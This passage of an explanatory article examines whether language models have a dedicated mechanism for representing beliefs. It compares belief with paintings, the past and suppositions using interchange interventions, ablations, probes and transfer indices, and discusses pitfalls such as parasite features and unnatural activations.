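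Deaf children with hearing parents who do not sign also pass the photograph task but struggle with false beliefs, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. These children get access to language late, so the contrast that Leslie used as evidence for a dedicated mechanism can also arise from a lack of language. The finding supports a role for language, but not for complement clauses in particular, because these children also miss years of conversation about what people think.

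### Where the debate stands, and what applies to language models

Psychologists agree that passing false-belief tasks requires general abilities such as memory and language. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (2006) explains that they disagree about whether it also requires a special mechanism. The dispute continues, and a popular compromise is that people have two systems for theory of mind, which is the starting point of *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children's Sensitivity to False Beliefs* (2024). In the usual version, a fast system appears in infancy and a more flexible one develops later with language and deliberate reasoning.

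Neuroscientists still use the contrast between beliefs and photographs to locate brain regions for theory of mind, as in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*. There is good evidence that some regions respond more strongly to stories about mental states. The evidence that people have a mechanism used only for beliefs is much weaker, because children have similar trouble with misleading signs and the brain-damaged patients had no problem confined to beliefs.

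None of this shows how a language model handles beliefs. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cautions that identical choices by people and models may come from different processes. Leslie's mechanism is supposed to be innate in people, whereas a model starts from random weights and learns to predict text. Training could still produce a specialised mechanism if that helped prediction, but even if people have one, that would not show that models do.

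Some explanations of human errors do not apply to language models. In the experiment by Callejas and colleagues, the story disappeared before the question, so people had to rely on memory. A transformer answering a question can still use its activations for every token of the story. Zaitchik-Samet also found that three-year-olds attributed false beliefs correctly if they had only heard where the object really was, but failed if they had seen it. A language model given a text always learns the location from words, like the children who had only heard it.

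The experimental designs carry over to language models more easily. Sahin and colleagues have already run the photograph control on models, though the dispute about that control applies there too. A mechanism that handles both beliefs and photographs cannot be exclusive to minds. But even if a mechanism handles only the beliefs, it might work for anything that can be wrong about the present, including a misleading sign. Researchers would need to test models with such signs to tell whether the mechanism is specific to minds.

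The theories also suggest different groupings to look for in a model. Leslie's theory groups belief with pretence and desire, and separates it from pictures. Perner's groups pictures with the past, because both require choosing the right situation, and groups belief with misleading signs. De Villiers's hypothesis suggests that belief might be grouped with reported speech, since "Anna says that the cup is blue" has the same grammar as "Anna believes that the cup is blue", while "In the painting, the cup is blue" does not.

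## What a separate mechanism for belief would look like in a transformer

Suppose a language model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In the painting the cup is green. In reality the cup is red" and then has to complete "Anna thinks the cup is". It has to store three colours and select the one Anna believes the cup to be. If the text describes only what Anna saw, the model also has to infer what she believes. The model could have a separate mechanism for belief at any of these steps.

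### Where belief could be separate

| Step | Prediction if belief has its own mechanism | Prediction if belief and painting share one |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a colour | Directions that replace Anna's colour leave the painted colour alone | The same directions replace both |
| Selecting a context at the question | Directions that switch the answer to the painted colour cannot switch it to Anna's | The same directions do both |
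| Working out an unstated colour | Inferring what Anna believes takes a step that inferring what a painting shows does not | The same step serves both |
| Attention heads | Disabling certain heads damages answers about Anna only | Disabling them damages both |
| Drawing inferences | Some change inside the model alters what it concludes from belief reports only | The same change alters what it concludes from paintings |

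Steele and colleagues call the directions that select a context a router. A router is easy to confuse with a value slot, because a swap at either can change "red" to "blue". To tell them apart, they copy directions from a text about a different object in a different colour. For example, the donor text might say that Ben believes the bowl is green and ask what Ben thinks. The receiving text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red, and ends with "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". The completion becomes "green" if the copied directions hold a colour, and "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if they select a context.

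An asserted belief is stated outright in the text, while a derived belief has to be inferred, for example from "Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see him repaint it red." A fair test of derived beliefs needs a control that also requires an inference, such as working out the cup's colour in a painting from "The artist finished the painting before Ben repainted the cup." If the text instead states the colour in the painting, any extra step the model takes for the belief might be one it takes for every inference.

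Similar caution applies to attention heads. A head's output is a vector that can carry several kinds of information, so one head can contribute to two tasks in different ways. The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger if a head's signal from a photograph story still works when a researcher inserts it into a belief story. Sahin and colleagues tested whether the same heads matter in both kinds of story and whether their signals transfer.

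A model could also store and select Anna's colour exactly as it does a painted one, but draw different conclusions from it in later layers. Testing this requires a text with two names for one thing, such as Superman and Clark Kent. Most people accept swapping the names after "yesterday" but not after "Lois believes" or "Lois says", so a model that disallowed the swap only for belief would differ from people.

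### What each test can show

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe that successfully decodes the property from an activation establishes only the first condition.

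*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that a model contains but does not use. The example adds one neuron to a language model to record whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but the neuron has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the gender from this neuron perfectly, although the model would behave exactly as before.

The condition about misrepresentation suggests a further check. Suppose the correct completion of "Anna thinks the cup is" is "blue", but a model answers "red". If certain directions encode the colour the model attributes to Anna, they should encode red in this case. If they encode blue, either the mistake arose later or the model does not rely on those directions.

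Ablation tests whether a model needs a subspace. The researcher removes the part of the activation that lies in it:

$$h' = h - RR^{\top}h$$

The columns of $R$ are again the learned directions. The model runs on an ordinary passage with the subspace they span removed and nothing copied from another text. If it can no longer answer questions about Anna, it needed something in that subspace. Removing a random subspace of the same size shows how much accuracy falls after any such removal, and questions about the painting show whether the damage is limited to belief. If accuracy barely falls, the subspace may be unused, but *Parasite Features* notes that language models can also compensate for a missing component.

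If removing one subspace lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% on questions about beliefs and from 98% to 95% on questions about paintings, belief may have its own mechanism, or belief questions may simply be harder and so more affected by damage to a shared mechanism. Greater difficulty cannot explain the results if removing another subspace sharply lowers accuracy on paintings but leaves accuracy on beliefs intact. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite results a double dissociation.

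Steele and colleagues found a double dissociation between reporting a colour and reasoning from it. They gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, while red and brown things go to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the recipient it named.

| Subspace swapped | Reported colour changes | Recipient changes |
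|---|---|---|
| Trained on the colour question | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on the recipient question | 32% | 100% |

In Falcon3-3B, a model from a different family, the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases, so the separation was much less clean. If a model had separate mechanisms for belief and painting, the same experiment should give a table like Qwen's, with belief and painting in place of colour and recipient.

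Cross-transfer is a direct test for shared processing. If a subspace trained on paintings also controls answers about beliefs, the two contexts share something the swap can act on. A failure is less informative, because the subspace may depend on the wording of the painting sentences. The researcher can check this with paraphrases such as "The painting shows a blue cup." If the subspace works on those but fails on beliefs, wording is a less likely explanation for the failure.

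### Why a comparison with fact is not enough

An experiment might find one set of directions that selects the colour Anna believes an object to be and another that selects its real colour. This would show that the model separates belief from fact, but not that belief has its own mechanism, because the same mechanism might also handle paintings and memories. Testing for a separate mechanism requires other non-actual contexts, each of which rules out a different explanation.

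| Control | How it resembles a belief report | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Yesterday the cup was blue" | The cup has a second colour | Nothing represents the cup |
| "In the painting the cup is blue" | Something represents the cup | A painting has no mind and need not be about the present |
| "According to the label, the cup is blue" | It can be wrong about the present | A label has no mind |
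| "Anna says that the cup is blue" | It has the same grammar and names a person | Anna may be lying |

If a mechanism for Anna's belief also handles "yesterday", it is not specific to minds or even to representations. If it handles the painting but not "yesterday", it may be specific to representations. The label control serves the same purpose as the misleading signs in the studies of children. A mechanism that handles belief but none of these controls would be a good candidate for a belief-only mechanism, though it might also handle hopes and desires.

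The comparison also has to keep the answer the same. In an ordinary false-belief story, making Anna's belief false instead of true also changes the correct answer, so a head that merely copies the answer would look like a head for false beliefs. Sahin and colleagues vary the two separately. Applied to the cup, their design would pair these stories:

- The cup is red, and Ben paints it blue while Anna watches.
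- The cup is blue, and Ben paints it red while Anna is away.

In both stories, Anna thinks the cup is blue, but her belief is false only in the one where she was away. An attention head that carries only the answer would have the same output in both stories, so swapping its output between them would have no effect. Sahin and colleagues built matching pairs for photographs and for Python lists. A Python variable can hold an independent copy of a list, which keeps the old values when the original changes, or it can be a second name for the same list, in which case it shows the new values.

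### The transfer index

Steele and colleagues measure sharing with a transfer index:

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{\text{cross-type effect} - \text{random floor}}{\text{within-type effect} - \text{random floor}}$$

The within-type effect is how often a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as paintings, switches the answer in that same kind of context. The cross-type effect is how often it switches the answer in another kind, such as beliefs. The within-type effect serves as the ceiling, and the random floor is how often a random subspace of the same size switches the answer.

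As an invented case, suppose that a subspace trained on paintings switches 80% of answers about beliefs, that a random subspace switches 30%, and that the ceiling is 100%. The index is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.30}{1.00 - 0.30} = \frac{0.50}{0.70} \approx 0.71$$

The subspace therefore achieves 71% of the control that training could add over a random subspace. This does not mean that beliefs and paintings share 71% of their machinery. Before the experiment, Steele and colleagues decided to count 70% or more as evidence of a shared mechanism, and lower values well above the floor as partial sharing.

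The index depends heavily on the floor. If random subspaces had switched 35% of answers in the invented case, the index would have been 0.69, just under the threshold. A single random draw can also give a poor estimate of the floor. When Steele and colleagues pushed activations along random directions in a related test, three draws at the same layer changed between 2% and 57% of answers, so they used 20 random directions as the comparison.

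An average can also hide a special status for belief. If the painting subspace has an index of 0.88 on each of dreams, memories and suppositions but only 0.20 on beliefs, the average is 0.71, which is above the threshold even though little control carries over to belief. Conversely, an index of 0.71 on belief would not make belief special if dreams and memories also scored 0.71. A researcher therefore has to compare transfer to and from belief with transfer among the other contexts.

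### Can a swap find a mechanism that is not there?

These swaps all depend on the assumption that a subspace that controls the answer is part of how the model normally produces it. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the usual way to find such subspaces, is based on causal abstraction, a theory in which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effects as changing the matching variables in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

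Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the theory allows such stories unless researchers restrict how they match activations to variables. DAS matches them with a rotation, which is a linear map. Sutter and colleagues show that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that at every layer some activation would produce each possible output.

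In the cup example, an unrestricted map could use the names and colours in an activation to compute which colour Anna believes the cup is, then output an activation that makes the model produce that colour. The swap would then succeed even if the model itself did not keep track of Anna's belief.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They had models read sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, then name the recipient. With a flexible non-linear map, swaps were 100% accurate even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A linear map was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained, though it sometimes did better than the model itself. The non-linear map did poorly on test sentences with names absent from its training data, which suggests it had memorised much of what it needed.

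Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard think such problems are best approached through generalisation and prediction. On this approach, a subspace trained on some cups and colours should also work on new ones, and researchers should be able to use it to predict the results of experiments that weren't used to find it.

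Restricting the search to linear maps helps, but *Parasite Features* shows that it is not enough. Suppose that one number in an activation records the subject's gender, $-1$ for "man" and $+1$ for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. Another number determines the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" gives $(-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman" gives $(1, -0.5)$, so both take a singular verb. Now copy the component along the diagonal between the two axes from "the woman" to "the man":

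$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The number that controls the verb is now positive, so the model continues "The man" with a plural verb. The swap makes the model appear to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although it does not. Sutter, Yao and their co-authors call this a parasite feature, because it combines two unrelated directions, one that only distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output.

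They found such a feature in how Llama-3.1-8B does addition. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. A linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation found a subspace that seemed to hold this carried digit, and swapping it changed answers by ten. But when they removed the subspace, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. The subspace could therefore control the answer even though the model's accuracy barely depended on it. Pure rotations, which DAS normally uses, were much less successful at finding parasite features, though the paper proves that rotations can find them under stricter conditions.

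Researchers disagree about how to recognise a spurious subspace. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap is misleading if it relies on a direction that normally has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. The test in *Parasite Features* is whether the joined directions are causally unrelated in the model's normal computation, which is harder to establish.

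In their belief experiments, Steele and colleagues use linear subspaces, subtract the effect of random subspaces, and test some of the learned subspaces by ablating them on ordinary passages. They also argue that a spurious subspace would be unlikely to transfer between contexts. This argument is weaker, because a parasite feature could also transfer if an unused direction marked beliefs and paintings in the same way. Ablation addresses the problem more directly because it tests whether the model needs the subspace when nothing has been swapped.

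Restricting DAS to linear maps could also make it miss a real mechanism for belief. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case where a pretrained language model used a variable that it stored non-linearly, but *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that models encode some information non-linearly. If a model encoded belief this way, a linear search might find only the mechanisms that belief shares with other contexts.

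## Whether the model marks a stored value as believed or true

A model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" could store "blue" with a mark showing that it is only believed. Or it could store both colours in the same way and work out which to use when it reaches the question. To distinguish these possibilities, Steele and colleagues made swaps in two places, at the colour words and at the last token of the question.

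Each passage gives the colour a character believes an object to be and the colour it really is, using two different colours from a set of four. The two clauses come in random order because base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, tend to repeat whichever colour came last. Four worked examples before each passage correct this tendency and are worded so that no simple copying rule gives the right answers. The main tests used three base models: Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI.

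| Model | Correct about the belief | Correct about the fact | Transfer between belief and fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

### One slot for both colours

The last column comes from the swaps at the colour words. Steele and colleagues first used DAS to find a few directions at "blue" that control the answer about Anna. They then applied the same directions to the word "red" in the clause about reality and asked the model for the real colour. If the model stored believed colours differently from real ones, directions learned from beliefs should have had little effect on this answer.

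They worked almost as well as on beliefs, with a transfer of 0.87 to 0.95, compared with about 0.03 for random subspaces. Transfer was similar in both directions. In OLMo-2, for example, it was 0.89 from belief to fact and 0.85 from fact to belief. In Qwen2.5-7B it was between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers, from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through the model. In the 14B model it was 0.94 when the passages used materials instead of colours.

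So these models have one value slot for believed and true colours. This is a modest result because "blue" is the same word in either clause, and the residual stream can carry a word's identity through many layers. A model with elaborate mechanisms for handling belief might still represent "blue" in the same directions everywhere. The shared slot makes it unlikely that the models treat belief separately at the storage step, but it gives little evidence about the later steps.

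### A perfect probe and a neutral slot

A linear probe seems to give the opposite result. Steele and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the 7B model. The probe had to tell from the activation at a colour word whether the word was in the belief clause or the reality clause. It was right every time at every layer from the first to the 28th, and its accuracy fell to near chance when they shuffled the labels. The activation at "blue" therefore does contain a mark that distinguishes believed colours from true ones.

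Both results can hold because the slot is only a small part of the activation. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number records the colour and another records the kind of clause:

$$h_{\text{blue}} = (\text{blue},\ \text{believed}) \qquad h_{\text{red}} = (\text{red},\ \text{real})$$

Swapping the first number changes the colour in either clause but leaves the second number unchanged. A probe can read the second number perfectly.

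The transfer result shows that the same directions control the colour in both clauses, but it does not rule out a mark in the slot itself. If the old and new colours come from the same kind of clause, any mark in the slot would be the same in both activations and would cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

Even a good probe may show little about whether the model uses the mark. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists.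 Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the tokens for image patches containing objects affect the model's answer, even though a probe can barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, a probe can easily decode the count from these tokens, but they no longer affect the answer, apparently because attention has stopped passing the count on.

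The model may still use the mark at "blue". At the question, attention heads have to retrieve "blue" and not "red", and they cannot do this by position alone because the order of the clauses varies. The earlier activations must therefore distinguish Anna's colour from the real one. They could do so through the mark that the probe reads, or the model could label the colours as first and second and keep track elsewhere of which clause was about Anna. Copying only the mark from "blue" to "red" would help to decide between these explanations. If the model then gave red as Anna's colour, it would be using the mark to find the answer.

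### Separate routers at the question

The other swaps were at the last token of the question. A plain question such as "The cup is" mentions neither Anna nor reality, and all the models complete it with the true colour in 75% to 100% of cases. This default makes sense because a sentence without a context builder is normally about how things are.

Steele and colleagues copied a few learned directions into this token from a separate passage, which they call an anchor, about a different object in a different colour. When the anchor said that Ben believes the bowl is green, for example, the model answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. With directions from an anchor about reality, the model gave the true colour where it would otherwise have given Anna's. Both results held in every case for all three models, on 90 test items each. The anchor's own colour never appeared as the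 answer, so the directions determine whether the model gives the believed or the true colour and do not carry a colour themselves.

The models have two routers, rather than a single switch between belief and reality that uses the same directions for both changes. When the researchers used each router for the other's job, it had at most 16% of its normal effect in Qwen2.5-14B, at most 1% in OLMo-2 and no effect in Mistral. The highest figure for any version of Qwen was 28%. The researchers had decided to call the routers separate if these cross-effects stayed below 30%, but they fixed this limit in advance only for the models other than Qwen. The exact limit hardly matters for Mistral and OLMo-2, because their cross-effects are so close to zero. The two subspaces are also nearly perpendicular. The cosine between their closest directions was between 0.19 and 0.28, where 0 means perpendicular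 and 1 means identical.

The belief router does not depend on the word "believes". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on passages with that word also worked on passages with "reckons" and "is convinced".

It might still have less to do with belief than its name suggests. The passages contain two colours, and the character's belief is always false, so a router that selected "the colour that is not the real one" would give the same answers as one that selected "the colour Anna believes it to be". *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière and Jones, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The study followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models through training and found that verbs such as "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief, even to a character who knew the truth.

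Another test counts against the simpler explanation, though only in one model. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B passages with three colours: the real one, the one a character believes is real, and the one a second character thinks the first believes is real. The third colour had its own router, with no cross-effect in either direction between it and the ordinary belief router. A rule that only excluded the real colour could not choose between the other two.

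### Removing a router

A 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because DAS searches for directions that change the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the directions it finds often change the answer more than copying the *entire* activation does. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to complete a movie review with "great" or "terrible". Copying the whole activation at the verb, in one middle layer, moved the model's preference about 10% as far as changing the whole review did, compared with 86% for a single direction learned by DAS.

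DAS can even produce effects that the model does not normally have. Across six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz identified 4,630 places where copying the whole activation had no detectable effect on the answer. At 4,300 of these places, DAS found a direction that did have an effect. They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole activation beside every learned effect. Steele and colleagues compare their subspaces with random ones, which shows that the training made a difference but not that the model normally relies on those subspaces.

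Ablation is better evidence on this point. Steele and colleagues removed the router for the question being asked while the models processed ordinary passages:

| Model and question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, belief | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, fact | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact | 77% | 2% |

Removing the other router, or a random subspace of the same size, left the answers largely intact. The models therefore need the belief router to report beliefs and the reality router to report facts. This double dissociation would be hard to explain if the routers were merely directions that DAS could exploit.

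Ablating the relevant router shifted the models' answers towards the other colour in the passage. The models could still read and name colours, but had lost the ability to choose the right one. The shift also suggests that the default to reality is more than a fallback for when nothing selects a colour. Otherwise, removing the reality router should have left answers about reality mostly correct.

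The routers in Qwen2.5-14B are slightly asymmetric. The belief router could perform 16% of the reality router's function, but the reality router could perform only 1% of the belief router's. Steele and colleagues consider this consistent with the model starting from reality, but Mistral and OLMo-2 show no such asymmetry. All the models default to reality in their answers, so the default does not depend on the asymmetry.

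*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, reports a comparable split between attention heads in Pythia-1B, found by an AI system that designs and runs its own interpretability experiments. The test passages give someone a belief that conflicts with a fact the model learned in training, for example that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles rather than New Jersey. Disabling one head reduced accuracy on what the person believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the fact remained at 71%. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%.

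These heads may have nothing to do with belief or reality as such. The text gives the believed city, but the model has to recall the real one. A head that copies from the text and heads that retrieve stored facts would produce the same pattern, even if the text said "in the film" instead of "James believes". The cup passages avoid this problem because they state both colours.

### Weak points in the evidence

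One control for the routers failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief router's directions into a question already about Anna's belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to anchors whose activations differ slightly from those the model normally produces at such questions. In Mistral the control was uninformative, because the answer stayed the same 67% of the time, hardly better than the 63% for a random subspace.

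Swaps often cause this kind of problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that combining parts of two natural activations can give an unnatural one. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that the model does not normally use. The ablations do not depend on anchors, so the failed control casts more doubt on the perfect success rate of the swaps than on the existence of the routers.

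The results for Qwen2.5-7B also depend on which passages it receives. The researchers required a minimum accuracy on both beliefs and facts before drawing conclusions about the mechanism. Qwen2.5-7B reached that minimum on only one of five samples of passages, while Qwen2.5-14B reached it on all five, with transfer at the colour words between 0.89 and 0.96. The 7B model's failure on the other four samples weakens the evidence in the second half of the ablation table, where it answered only 60% of belief questions correctly before anything was removed, and the OLMo-2 result is much stronger.

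All the passages are short and formulaic, with one object and a colour stated outright in each clause. The probe and the tests with "reckons" and "is convinced" each used a single model. Steele and colleagues locate the slot and the routers only within a broad band of layers, and have not traced the routers to particular attention heads.

Smaller models cannot do the task reliably. The worked examples that raised Qwen2.5-7B to 95% led Qwen2.5-3B to answer by clause order, and its answers about beliefs got worse. Yet the 3B model reached 87% with four worked examples on passages where it had to infer a belief from what a character saw. It can attribute a belief to Anna, but it cannot keep that belief apart from a conflicting fact in the same text. In another test with two conflicting values, a 3B model chose the true one so often that it did worse than guessing. These failures complicate any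 comparison of belief with paintings, memories and suppositions, because Steele and colleagues ran their main transfer tests between those contexts on models of about this size.

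## Whether belief shares its selection mechanism with fiction, time and hypotheticals

A router that selects Anna's colour might work only for beliefs, or it might select any colour other than the real one. To find out, Steele and colleagues trained subspaces on one kind of context and applied them to others in three models of about 3 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. In all three, a subspace trained on one context controlled answers about the others far more often than a random subspace did. They conclude that one mechanism handles all these contexts and that belief has no special status. The tests do not show whether a model selects Anna's colour and a painted colour in the same way when a text contains both.

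### Nine contexts

The nine contexts are paintings, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, suppositions, possibilities, beliefs and reported speech. Each passage gives an object one colour in reality and another in one of these contexts, for example "In reality, the cat is brown. In the dream, the cat is red." Steele's public collection of such passages, the Mental Spaces Corpus, lists the controls. The clauses come in random order and the colours are arbitrary, so a model can't identify the right colour just by repeating the last one mentioned or using general knowledge.

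In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at a later mention of the object recovered the non-actual colour 89% to 95% of the time in all nine contexts. With four different wordings for each context, its accuracy fell to between 69% and 84%, still far above the 25% to 27% it reached on shuffled labels.

The activations also contain a mark for the context that is independent of colour. Steele and colleagues looked for a direction that distinguishes "in reality" from "in the movie" in passages about hair, wealth, height, material and size. A direction found with one property identified the context for other properties with 0.83 accuracy in Qwen and 0.89 in Pythia. It also transferred almost perfectly between people and objects. A mark this general could help a router, but finding it with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

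### From suppositions to beliefs

The causal test covered a smaller set of five contexts. One of its transfers went from suppositions to beliefs:

1. Give the model a passage in which a flower is red in reality but "if things were different, the flower would be white". End with a question that doesn't specify a context, which the model normally answers with the real colour.
2. Run a donor text that contains only the supposition, and save the activation at its last token.
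3. Copy eight directions from the donor's activation into the last token of the passage. Adjust these directions by DAS until the swap reliably changes the answer from "red" to "white".
4. Keep the directions fixed and make the same kind of swap on a passage in which the flower is red but Alice believes it is green.

If the answer changes from "red" to "green", that shows that directions learned only from suppositions can also select a believed colour. Steele and colleagues repeated this test for other pairs of contexts, with 160 new test items per pair and three training runs per model.

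| Model | Success in the same context | Success in other contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

Random subspaces of the same size changed the answer in only 28% to 38% of cases. The average index is above the preset threshold of 0.7 in every model, but the lowest runs for Qwen and Falcon3 fall below it. The threshold is arbitrary, so it matters more that, in both models, more than a quarter of the control that training added did not carry over to other contexts.

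Four directions worked about as well as eight. Using only two lowered the index by 0.14 in Qwen and 0.22 in Pythia, even though one or two directions are enough to control painted colours almost fully in these models. The most important directions may therefore differ between contexts.

Paintings were a partial exception in all three models. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well to other contexts than subspaces trained on anything else. Fauconnier's theory gives no reason to expect this.

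Steele and colleagues also tested a context they had not trained on, the future. A subspace trained on the past changed answers about the future in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with 27% to 33% for random subspaces. This shows that the sharing extends beyond the contexts used in training, but the past and the future are closely related, so the result is weak evidence about belief.

### Which contexts resemble each other

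The transfer index shows how much contexts overlap on average. To see which ones are most alike, Steele and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the mark of one context and tested it on the others. They sorted the nine contexts into four classes:

- belief and reported speech
- suppositions and possibilities
- the past and yesterday
- paintings, films and dreams

Probes scored 0.89 to 0.92 when transferred within a class and 0.53 to 0.76 when transferred between classes. If a probe only has to distinguish a non-actual context from reality, guessing scores 0.5, so at the low end of the between-class range, a probe trained on one class barely helps to identify another. The models therefore separate belief from contexts about paintings or yesterday, but no more sharply than they separate the other classes from each other.

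Steele and colleagues focused most on the boundary between belief and suppositions, because belief reports seem to block swaps of names that ordinary counterfactuals allow. If models handled the two differently for this reason, transfer between them should be unusually poor. It was at or above the average between classes in all three models. In the causal test, it exceeded that average by 0.08 in Qwen, 0.03 in Pythia and 0.09 in Falcon3.

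This null result is some evidence against a boundary around belief. The probes detected the other boundaries, where scores fell by 0.16 to 0.37, so they should have detected one of that size around belief. But three of the four classes have only two members, so one unusual context could shift an average considerably.

Wording could also explain some of the classes. In the corpus, the clauses about dreams, films and paintings all begin with "In the", while "Alice believes" and "Alice says" share the construction that de Villiers studied in children. Researchers could test whether a class is based on meaning or grammar by comparing "Alice believes the cup is blue" with "In Alice's opinion, the cup is blue", which has the same grammar as "In the painting".

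The Falcon3 results again show why marks and mechanisms have to be tested separately. Falcon3's marks are the most similar across contexts, with an average probe transfer of 0.76 compared with about 0.60 in Qwen and Pythia. But it has the lowest transfer index in the causal test.

### Contexts inside contexts

Some phrases combine contexts. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" describes a past belief, and Alice may now believe the cup is red. A model could handle her past belief like any other belief, or it could use a separate router for the combination of belief and time.

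Steele and colleagues tested four combinations in larger models, most of them instruction-tuned. As in their study of belief and reality, they made swaps at the colour words and at the question:

| Combination | Transfer at the colour word | Effect of each router on the other's answer | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| "used to believe" | 0.90 | none | 2 |
| a painting of a photograph | 0.93 | none | 2 |
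| a photograph of a painting | 0.89 | at most 0.02 | 2 |
| a painting within a belief | 0.97 | at most 0.02 | 3 |

A combined context, such as what Alice used to believe, shares a value slot with the simpler context of what she believes now, but each has its own router. The router for her past belief always selected the colour from that belief, but could not select the colour from her current one. Steele and colleagues describe this as the model creating a new router when a text builds a new context.

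The evidence for the slot is narrower than the evidence for the routers. For "used to believe", the figure of 0.90 comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alone. The test with a painting of a photograph also needed a different prompt, because at first the model could not reliably answer questions about the painting. The researchers had decided beforehand to test the mechanism only if accuracy exceeded 80% on all three questions (about reality, the photograph and the painting).

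Second-order belief, or belief about someone's belief, shows the same pattern. A passage might say that Ben thinks the cup is blue and that Anna knows it is red, and then ask what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace at the value, trained on ordinary beliefs, kept 90% of its effect on second-order beliefs, and one trained on second-order beliefs had its full effect on ordinary ones. The separate router for second-order belief was found in a different model, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. Steele and colleagues call the second-order result their least replicated.

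The experiments had to use different models because few could do both tasks. Without worked examples, base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed the second-order questions, usually giving the real colour. Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 9% to 94%. But the base models at 7 and 14 billion parameters reached 99% or 100% once the prompt led them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, so they could combine the two steps but did not do so unprompted.

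Capable models handled nearly all the combinations that the researchers tried, including "no longer believes", "once said" and "would believe if the lights were on", but they struggled with "might believe". When told that Anna believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, models gave the possible colour in only 4% to 62% of cases and otherwise mostly gave the colour she actually believes it is. Steele and colleagues interpret this as a failure to open a separate context for the possibility.

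But some of these answers may be correct. Under the standard clause for possibility, anything true is also possible. So if Anna believes the cup is red, "red" is a true completion of "Anna might believe the cup is". A fairer test would use a phrase that excludes her actual belief, such as "Anna could have had a different belief about the cup, namely that it was".

### A router for belief or a switch away from reality?

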